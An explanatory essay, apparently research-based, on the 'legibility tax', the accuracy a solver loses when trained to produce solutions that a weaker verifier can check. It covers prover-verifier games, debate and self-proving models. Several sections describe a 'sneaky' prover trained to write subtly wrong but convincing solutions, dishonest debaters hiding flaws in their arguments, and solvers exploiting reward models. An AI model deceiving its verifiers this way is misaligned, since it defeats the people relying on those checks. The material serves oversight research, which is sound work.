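# The accuracy cost of training AI solvers to produce checkable solutions

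## What makes a solution checkable, and how the cost is measured

Developers usually train language models to solve mathematics problems, write programs and answer scientific questions by rewarding correct final answers. But a correct answer is of little use to a reader who cannot tell that it is correct. Some researchers therefore also train the model to present its solution so that a weaker model, a person or a proof-checking program can verify it. This can reduce accuracy. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured such a loss on grade-school mathematics and called it a legibility tax, meaning the accuracy that a model loses through training to be legible, compared with a model trained only to be correct. Other methods seem to avoid the loss, and the developers of at least one have claimed a gain. The apparent size of the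 tax depends a good deal on what one counts and which model one compares with.

### Solvers and verifiers

A solver is a model that produces an answer to a problem together with a written solution, and a verifier judges that solution. In the main experiments of Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, the verifier was a small language model from the same GPT-4 family as the solver, with about a thousandth of the solver's pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial training on text). Small models take little compute to run. They also stand in for people who must one day judge systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can vary the gap between the two models to see what changes.

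People can also check solutions. Kirchner and colleagues paid contractors to judge solutions to grade-school problems and gave them 45 seconds for each. The time limit matters because a contractor with ten minutes could work out the problem and compare answers, and then the quality of the written solution would hardly affect the judgment.

A proof-checking program mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, which a person or model writes in a language such as Lean. It can't check informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so a person or a language model has to judge those. Autoformalization is the attempt to translate informal statements and proofs into a formal language by machine.

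### Completeness and soundness

A solver's solutions are checkable by a given verifier if the verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if it accepts the solver's correct solutions, and sound if it rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it. Both properties are needed because a verifier can trivially be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

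Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the solver to get every problem right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model may well fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept a solution whenever its answer is right. This is more useful for measuring a legibility tax, because if checkability includes correctness by definition, one cannot sensibly ask how much correctness a solver gave up for checkability.

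No neural network satisfies either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a verifier that recognises most correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones, even after a limited search for wrong solutions that convince it.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the same experiments, includes a simple example. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. A solution from late in the legibility training starts with Aliya's age, 3, then calculates Shawna's as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. A reader can check each step against one phrase of the problem.

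Suppose a solver had written this instead: "f/a = 15 and f − s = 12a = 36, hence 36 + 9; also 3 × 15, which is 50 − 5. Answer: 45." Every equation in this invented example is true and the answer is right, but the reader has to guess what the letters stand for and notice that half the line is redundant. Kirchner and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a solver for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct.

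OpenAI published two examples of convincing wrong solutions from a solver instructed to mislead. The cruder one gets Shawna's age right but then miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36, an error a calculator would catch. The other, from a later round of training, gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the factor of 5 applies only to the father's age, so a verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept the solution.

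Completeness requires the verifier to accept both solutions that end in 45, and soundness requires it to reject the 36 and the 75. Small models make both kinds of mistake. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that roughly 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. On competition mathematics, the correct solutions that judges rejected tended to have unusual notation or a non-standard derivation, so one would expect the tangled solution above to be rejected too.

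Legibility, the looser of the two notions, is how easily and reliably a human or model reader can follow a solution and judge whether it is correct. A legible solution need not show how the model actually reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues treat that as a separate property, explainability, and a solution may have either without the other.

### Rewards, reasoning and selection

Many methods for making solutions checkable use reinforcement learning. The solver writes several solutions to a problem, each solution receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned to grade text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the common method of training reward models on people's preferences between pieces of text. He also warns that the score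 is at best a proxy for what the developers want, so a solver can raise it without getting any better.

In mathematics, a program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this as a defence against solvers that exploit a reward model's flaws, and notes that it has worked on mathematics and coding tasks that are easy to verify but not on tasks that are hard to verify. The usual term, "verifiable rewards", can mislead because the answer key exists only during training. Someone who poses a new problem has no key, and a solver with an excellent record on verifiable rewards may still produce solutions that nobody can check.

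Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, while process supervision rewards or penalises each step of the reasoning. In a prover–verifier game, the solver, called the prover, receives a reward that depends on convincing a verifier, and the verifier learns to reject wrong solutions.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Users of earlier models obtained it by asking the model to think step by step. Current reasoning models learn to produce it through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this training in effect searches for whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. The chain of thought may be the same text as the solution that a reader gets, as it was for Kirchner and colleagues, or the model may write its solution separately.

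A system can also use a verifier after training, through best-of-N, in which the solver writes N solutions and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This requires no further training of the solver. A common alternative is majority voting, which keeps the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a larger N gives a best-of-N system more chances to find a good solution, but also more chances to find a bad one that the reward model overrates.

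### Leike's three taxes

The word "tax" comes from AI safety, where an alignment tax is any performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time that the work adds before release. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The added calendar time was about nine months for GPT-3, and he put it at three months by the time of writing.

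The legibility tax is a performance tax. Methods that produce checkable solutions can also incur the other kinds of tax, because training a verifier and a solver against each other for several rounds takes computation and time. Published comparisons, however, mostly report accuracy. A performance tax can also be negative. Leike noted that alignment training had sometimes raised scores on several benchmarks.

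He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute (the computation spent on answering, as opposed to training) needed to recover it. If the safer model needs T% more compute to match the old performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always run best-of-2 writes two solutions instead of one, so its tax is 100%. His other example was a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and he calculated its tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader of the post pointed out that this is a mistake. Nine tenths of the tasks use the same compute as before and one tenth use four times as much, so the total is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the old compute, and the tax is 30%.

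OpenAI made a similar conversion in its work on monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from its reasoning and actions. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax", and on the same page also uses the term for the small loss of capability that remains. The tax does not include the longer wait for an answer.

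The acceptable tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can switch to a competitor, but he thought a much higher tax would be acceptable for systems that do safety research. If such research costs 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that share to only 11%.

The conversion fails when no amount of extra compute can recover the lost performance. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough samples, the model produces at least one correct solution for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43% because it often fails to select a correct one.

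### Compared with what?

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before that training to after it. Kirchner and colleagues instead compare their model with one trained only for correctness. The choice of baseline can determine whether an experiment shows a tax. OpenAI reports that legibility training achieved half the improvement that training for correctness did. This is a gain over the starting model, so the first method finds no tax, while the second finds a tax equal to half the improvement from correctness training.

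The correctness-only solver is the better baseline for deciding how to train a solver, but only if it and the game-trained solver received equal training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their two solvers' training was not quite equal. The correctness-only solver trained for a fixed 8,000 steps, while the rounds of the game in their main results ended whenever the misleading solutions had become as convincing as the honest ones. They could also have stopped the correctness-only solver earlier, when it was less accurate and more legible, but they knew of no principled rule for choosing when to stop. Kim and Lee suggest that in games of this type, some of the accuracy loss may come from the prover writing its proof without scratch reasoning beforehand, rather than from the demand for legibility.

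Methods can also be compared at equal inference compute, which has reversed at least one result. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With 32 verdicts per solution, best-of-N matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, so it looked more efficient. But each verdict could be twice as long as a solution. By the paper's formula, a solution with 32 verdicts takes as much compute as 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 solutions without any. Measured by total inference compute, best-of-N needed 8 times as much as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%. Leike's figure of 100% for best-of-2 likewise counts only the compute used to write the second solution. That is a fair approximation when the verifier is a thousandth of the solver's size, but a poor one when it is as large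 as the solver and writes at length.

The checker's time also matters, and accuracy figures leave it out. Suppose a person has one hour to check solutions, and a legible solution takes 45 seconds to check while an illegible one takes three minutes. The person can check 80 legible solutions or 20 illegible ones. If the legible solver is right 60% of the time, the illegible one is right 80% of the time, and the person makes no mistakes, the hour yields 48 confirmed answers from the legible solver or 16 from the illegible one. These numbers are hypothetical, but Kirchner and colleagues measured their contractors' speed and accuracy, and found that training the solver for correctness alone made the contractors slower and less accurate.

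### Eighty right answers against sixty

Suppose two solvers each attempt 100 problems. Solver A gets 80 right, but nobody can tell which 80. Solver B gets 60 right, and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 5% of its incorrect ones. The verifier accepts 57 correct solutions and 2 incorrect ones, and rejects the other 41, 3 of which were correct.

The legibility tax is 20 points when measured by accuracy alone. If a right answer scores 1, a withheld answer 0, and a wrong answer −c, solver A scores 80 − 20c and solver B scores 57 − 2c. The two scores are equal when 18c = 23, so B is the better choice once c exceeds about 1.28.

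That is a low threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring rules of this form for tests of language models and shows how to convert the penalty into a confidence level. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1.28 corresponds to about 56%, so anyone who would want to be more than 56% sure before acting on an answer should prefer B.

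But the assumption that nobody can tell A's right answers from its wrong ones is extreme. Even a poor verifier, which accepts 90% of A's correct solutions and half of its incorrect ones, would let through 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Cost of a wrong answer | A, unchecked | A, poorly checked | B, well checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 49 |
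| 9 | −100 | −18 | 39 |

Solver B beats the poorly checked A only when c exceeds 1.875. If A's verifier were as good as B's, A would deliver 76 right answers and 1 wrong, and B would lose at any value of c. B's advantage therefore comes entirely from A's solutions being harder to judge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, sets c at 4. At that value the unchecked A is worth exactly nothing, because the required confidence is 80%, which is all that A can offer. At higher values of c, a user does better to ignore the unchecked A.

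B can try to recover the lost accuracy in Leike's way, by trying again whenever the verifier rejects its first attempt. Assume for now that all problems are equally hard, so that each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, and that the verifier's errors are independent. Out of 100 problems, the system then delivers about 80 right answers and 3 wrong ones. B needs a second attempt on 41 of the 100 problems, so the tax is 41%. With further attempts, the share of problems answered correctly approaches a ceiling. Iyengar derives this ceiling in general as the share of right answers among those that the verifier accepts, which here is 57 out of 59, or about 97%.

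Suppose instead that B always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Extra attempts then add almost only wrong answers, because the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each failed attempt. After up to ten attempts per problem, the system delivers 60 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Leike's conversion can't be applied here because B never reaches 80.

Real solvers fall between these cases, often close to the second. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them, but the solve rates Iyengar measured give only 61%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. Adding judges has limited benefit because they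 tend to accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models Iyengar tested as judges.

The 5% describes only the mistakes that B happens to make, so it may not hold for other mistakes. Training that rewards a solver for getting past the verifier can push it toward wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Soundness therefore covers solutions written to fool the verifier as well as honest errors.

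## Why a checkable answer can be harder to produce than a correct one

Requiring checkable solutions narrows a developer's choice of solvers. Among the solvers that fit a fixed budget for training and inference, only some always justify their correct answers in a way that a given verifier accepts. The most accurate of these can't be more accurate than the best solver within the budget, because it is itself one of the solvers within the budget.

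Requiring checkable solutions does not reduce accuracy if every correct answer has a justification that the verifier accepts and that the solver can find within its computation budget. But an acceptable justification may not exist, perhaps because the verifier lacks a concept that every short argument needs. Or it may exist but take far more computation to find than the answer did.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the argument that allows for verifier errors. Suppose a verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever supporting argument the solver provides. If the verifier accepts a share β of the solver's answers, the solver must be right on at least β − s of the problems. For example, if s is 1% and the verifier accepts 95% of the answers, the solver is right at least 94% of the time. Accuracy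 gives no such lower bound on the acceptance rate, because a solver can be right every time without the verifier accepting any of its answers.

### A composite number without its factors

We can use Fermat's little theorem to show that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. The theorem states that if p is a prime that does not divide a, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. If 91 were prime, $2^{90}$ would therefore leave remainder 1 on division by 91. Now $2^{12}$ is 4,096, which is 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1, and so does its seventh power, $2^{84}$. Multiplying $2^{84}$ by $2^6$ gives $2^{90}$, which therefore leaves the same remainder as $2^6$. That remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime.

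A verifier who can only multiply can't use Fermat's test, and needs to see 7 × 13 to confirm that 91 is composite. Those factors are easy to find, but suppose the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. A computer can run Fermat's test on it almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. A solver could therefore correctly call a thousand such numbers composite without convincing this verifier once.

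How hard it is to produce a checkable answer depends on the verifier as well as the problem. A verifier who knows Fermat's little theorem and can calculate remainders would accept the remainder of 64 when $2^{90}$ is divided by 91 as proof that 91 is not prime. The solver still has to choose its evidence with some care. The same test with 3 in place of 2 would not settle the question, because $3^6$ is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, so $3^{90}$ leaves remainder 1, just as it would if 91 were prime.

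### Deciding and searching

A better verifier removes the gap for 91, but *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) gives reason to think that a better verifier won't always remove it. The paper studies NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). The decision problem is to say whether a proof exists, and the search problem is to find one. Search reduces to decision if someone with instant answers to the decision problem could use them to find a proof in polynomial time.

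For many well-known problems, a method that decides whether a solution exists can also be used to find one. Suppose a logical formula has 20 variables, each either true or false, and some assignment of values makes the formula true. To find such an assignment, we first use the method to decide whether the formula can still be true with the first variable set to true. If it can, we keep that setting, and otherwise we set the variable to false. Repeating this for each variable in turn, with the earlier settings kept, gives a full assignment after at most 20 decisions. Search reduces to decision in this way for every NP-complete problem, the hardest problems in NP.

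Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem concerns the rest of NP and depends on the assumption that EE ≠ NEE. EE is the class of problems that a deterministic computer can solve in at most $2^{c2^n}$ steps, where n is the input length and c is a constant. NEE is the corresponding class for nondeterministic computers, which can guess a proof and then only have to check it. If the two classes differ, NP contains a question for which search does not reduce to decision, whatever kind of proof the verifier asks for. The difficulty with 91, by contrast, came from asking for factors in particular.

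Letting the verifier question the prover and toss coins doesn't help in general either. Bellare and Goldwasser showed this under a slightly different assumption, that randomised algorithms with a bounded chance of error can't solve every problem in NEE in double-exponential time.

Their most natural candidate for such a gap comes from number theory. A number x is a square modulo N if some $y^2$ leaves the same remainder as x on division by N. A prover that can recognise squares but can't factor N can show that x is *not* a square. The verifier secretly picks a random r and sends the remainder of either $r^2$ or $xr^2$, and the prover has to identify which was sent. If x is not a square, $xr^2$ isn't one either, so the prover always answers correctly. If x is a square, the prover can't tell the two cases apart and has to guess, so it passes k rounds with probability $2^{-k}$. But Bellare and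 Goldwasser knew of no general way for the same prover to show that x *is* a square, because the known methods required factoring N, except for special kinds of N.

I would be wary of citing this theorem to explain any legibility tax measured in language models. It guarantees that there are questions for which a checkable answer is harder to produce than a correct one, but not that anyone would want to ask them, and it doesn't estimate how common they are in mathematics or programming. It also rests on an unproved assumption that implies P ≠ NP, and Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

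### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A verifier must also guard against solvers that argue for wrong answers, and the precautions can keep honest solvers from getting correct answers accepted. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in tests of debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters defend different answers. One breaks its argument into subclaims, then they pick a disputed subclaim and break that down, repeating this until they reach a step that a human judge can assess. The hope was that the judge could check an enormous argument by looking at a small part of it.

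Barnes and Christiano used people as debaters, on physics questions among others, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number known to be composite. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and offers two subclaims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The honest debater's own argument is a proof that a certain primality test works, and the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge hears each side say that the other has made a mistake, without locating it, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

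Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from the honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, they suggest, a debater keeps choosing subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater ends up with either a true claim to defend or a set of useful false claims to build on.

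A careful judge will then distrust long arguments, including correct ones. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion. Spot checks don't help much. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random finds it 5% of the time. Writing out everything for inspection may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a human could judge can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that an AI could judge is short.

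Some knowledge doesn't take the form of an argument. Most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could write down reasons that would let a stranger confirm who it is. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about experts, who are justifiably 90% confident of far more than they could demonstrate to a layperson step by step. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many cases. Others can test that confidence against the expert's track record, but a track record only shows how often the expert is right. Amit and colleagues imagine a student whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has just answered 42. The student can't tell from the score whether this answer is correct.

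### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the second debater, the estimator, assigns them probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and commits to whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until human judgment settles it in the last round. The prover also earns rewards for correctly predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

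Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, and both it and the estimator can determine that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where neither side can find it.

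An honest prover wins provided that it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Erasing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten indispensable steps, changing any one step is enough to change the conclusion. If that step is chosen at random, each step changes with probability 1/10, so ρ is 10, and longer proofs are less stable.

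The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where d is the depth of the debate. At depth 3 that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof, so the training signal weakens quickly as arguments become less stable. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol tends to reject them, even when they are correct. As in the constraint argument, the protocol gains soundness by losing some correct answers. Mathematical proofs are clearly at risk, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check those in Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

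Soundness doesn't require stability. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computation that the prover can't beat on average. However, the bound on that computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof doesn't show how to build the estimator, because its procedure needs the true answers. Training would have to find one, and the paper reports no training experiments. Its July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability using the wrong probabilities.

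### How a verifier can improve the solver

The constraint argument compares the best solvers possible within a budget, but training seldom finds those. Kim and Lee quote a legibility tax from the OpenAI experiments, a drop from 80% to 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. These problems have short solutions in plain arithmetic, so it is hard to believe that a capable solver could find the correct answer but not justify it on a fifth of them. Most of the loss probably comes from the training. If so, a different way of training with a verifier might raise accuracy instead.

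One possible gain is more training data. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 10,000 problems with an answer key and 90,000 without. The solver gets half of the second group right, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 2% of its incorrect ones. The verifier then passes 40,500 correct solutions and 900 incorrect ones. That gives the developer over 41,000 new examples, nearly 98% of them correct, from problems that outcome supervision couldn't have used. Accepted solutions also show the solver how to reach an answer, which an answer key doesn't.

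The verifier is also useful after training, because it can filter out wrong answers and have the solver try again. If these gains outweigh the accuracy lost by requiring justifications, accuracy rises overall and the tax is negative. This is consistent with the constraint argument, because the improved solver would be at least as accurate if it no longer had to justify its answers. Ordinary training for correctness had not found that unrestricted solver.

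Amit and colleagues develop two ways to train what they call self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier, over several rounds of questions if necessary. Their verifier is a hand-written program that a person has proved sound, unlike the verifiers in most prover–verifier games. In the first method, transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In the second, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own exchanges and training reinforces the accepted ones. The second method doesn't need an answer key, but it has to start with a model that already succeeds sometimes, which transcript learning can provide.

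When proofs are hard to find, one can sometimes produce the accepted transcripts by working backwards. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but it is easy to multiply two primes and record the product along with its factors. Amit and colleagues suggest generating training data this way, provided that the resulting problems resemble the ones the model will be given in use. Having worked examples does not guarantee that a model can learn to factor.

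Amit and colleagues trained a model to find greatest common divisors and prove its answers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7. A short proof is that 7 divides both numbers and 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7, so any common divisor of 91 and 35 must also divide 7. Such an equation always exists, and an extension of Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. Yet after transcript learning, the model gave the right divisor for 98.8% of inputs and proved it for only 60.3%. When the training transcripts also included intermediate steps of the calculation, the model proved 96.7% of its answers and was right on 98.6%.

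This is the clearest measurement of the gap between being correct and being checkable, because nothing about the problem forces a gap. The model hadn't learned to find the proofs, and more detailed examples nearly fixed that while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points. The measurement can't show whether learning to prove answers makes a solver more accurate, since a model trained without proofs was already right on almost all inputs. Amit and colleagues also point to the success of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they regard as implementing their second method. But in mathematics those rewards usually depend only on the final answer, so the solver doesn't have to prove anything.

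*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that suitable equilibria of a one-message game correspond to complete and sound protocols. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) found that this correspondence fails without certain restrictions on the players' strategies. It also proved a correspondence for a game in which both players learn and the verifier questions the prover over several rounds. That result holds when a valid proof system exists and the players are penalised for the verifier's worst-case error, whereas ordinary training minimises average error.

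In Hammond and Adam-Day's larger experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. After training, the verifiers in the two best protocols were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier had come to reject almost every program, and it did much better once Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true ones during training. The same change made every protocol more reliable on the programs that verifiers repeatedly got wrong.

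These figures measure how well the verifier judges programs, none of which the prover wrote. They support the filtering half of the case for a negative tax by showing that a weak model can learn to get useful help from a stronger one it has no reason to trust. Neither this experiment nor the one on common divisors found that having to convince a verifier made a solver more accurate.

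## Training solvers against weak verifiers

Nobody knows how to write a provably sound verifier like Amit and colleagues' for arguments in ordinary prose, so most prover–verifier games train the verifier as well as the prover. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with small networks and yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024, in their grade-school math experiments.

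### A prover that always argues for "yes"

In the 2021 game, the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Their rewards therefore align when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". A verifier that accepts every message gets all the "no" questions wrong, and one that ignores the messages gets no help from them. The verifier does best by accepting only evidence that the prover can't supply when the right answer is "no".

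In one test task, the verifier has to decide whether the plus sign in a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares is blue. It can process only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover to provide a location. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise those of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier checked that location and rejected patches that weren't a blue plus.

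A verifier could reach high accuracy during training by recognising some quirk in the prover's false messages, without learning to check anything. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a second test, they optimised the messages directly. The frozen verifier still accepted true claims and rejected false ones almost every time, whereas a verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

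The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. If the prover goes first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to answer "no" more often. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that has no reason to send good ones. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses, it can always give that question's answer without needing evidence. The equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game correspond exactly to complete and sound protocols only when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question. Their simulations used ordinary alternating training because the verifier-first version takes a lot of computation.

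### A theorem with no legibility tax in it

Kirchner and colleagues kept the verifier-first order but let the prover choose its own answer to each problem. Write $c(x,z)=1$ if solution $z$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$, between 0 and 1, be the verifier's score. A prover $\pi$ from a family of models $\mathcal{H}$ is checkable by $v$ under two conditions:

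- Completeness: for every problem $x$, $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$.
- Soundness: for every prover $\pi'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every $x$, if $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

The soundness condition covers only provers from the same family, because the aim is to trust one kind of model, not to withstand every possible adversary. Both conditions judge a solution by its final answer, so one that reaches the right answer, 45, through two errors that cancel out still counts as correct.

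The prover now has two roles. In the helpful role it writes $h(x)$, which should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it writes $s(x)$, which should be wrong and convincing. The verifier's reward is

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the truth. The prover's reward is

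$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

The second argument of $r$ is 1 when the solution suits its role, meaning it is correct for the helpful role or incorrect for the sneaky role. A solution that suits its role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit their role, more convincing ones must get higher rewards.

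Theorem 1 states that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first and the prover gives its best response. If both properties hold, the helpful role already earns the maximum reward, no wrong solution can raise the sneaky role's reward, and the verifier makes no errors, so no player gains by changing. Conversely, suppose the players are at an equilibrium but some wrong solution would get a score above zero. The sneaky role could earn more by switching to it on that one problem, which contradicts the equilibrium. Likewise, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong could earn more by switching to a right solution.

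These switches are possible only because the theorem allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions. Such a prover can answer every problem correctly and can change one solution without affecting the rest, but no language model can do either. Since an unrestricted prover can become checkable without losing accuracy, the theorem can't help predict a legibility tax.

The proof also assumes that some verifier makes no errors. A verifier that stored all the answers would meet this assumption, and it could check a solution consisting only of "45". So the theorem doesn't explain why solutions should become readable. If they do, it is because the actual verifier is too weak to solve the problems itself and needs the steps to check the answers. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that training may not reach an equilibrium.

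### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to a public set of grade-school problems. They trained the verifier on half of the combined set and the prover on the other half.

Each round starts with training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. In practice, its score $V(x,z)$ can be any number. If two solutions score $V_1$ and $V_2$, the implied probability that the first is better is $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

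The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, drawn from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds. The examples for round 3 therefore include tricks that worked in round 2. Later verifiers get more varied data, though the number of solutions per problem stays the same.

Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against the new verifier. A single model plays both prover roles, each half the time, and a line in its prompt determines which. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

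Both models start every round from their initial weights, and only the verifier's data mixture changes. So the round 5 prover has had one round of training, against a verifier trained on earlier provers' misleading solutions.

### Four solutions, four ways to reward them

The main experiments used what Kirchner and colleagues call the signed relative convincingness reward. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score gives a centred score $V'$. The reward is then

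$$R_{\text{SRC}}(z) = \begin{cases} a\,\big(2c(x,z)-1\big)\,V'(x,z) & \text{if } V'(x,z) > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

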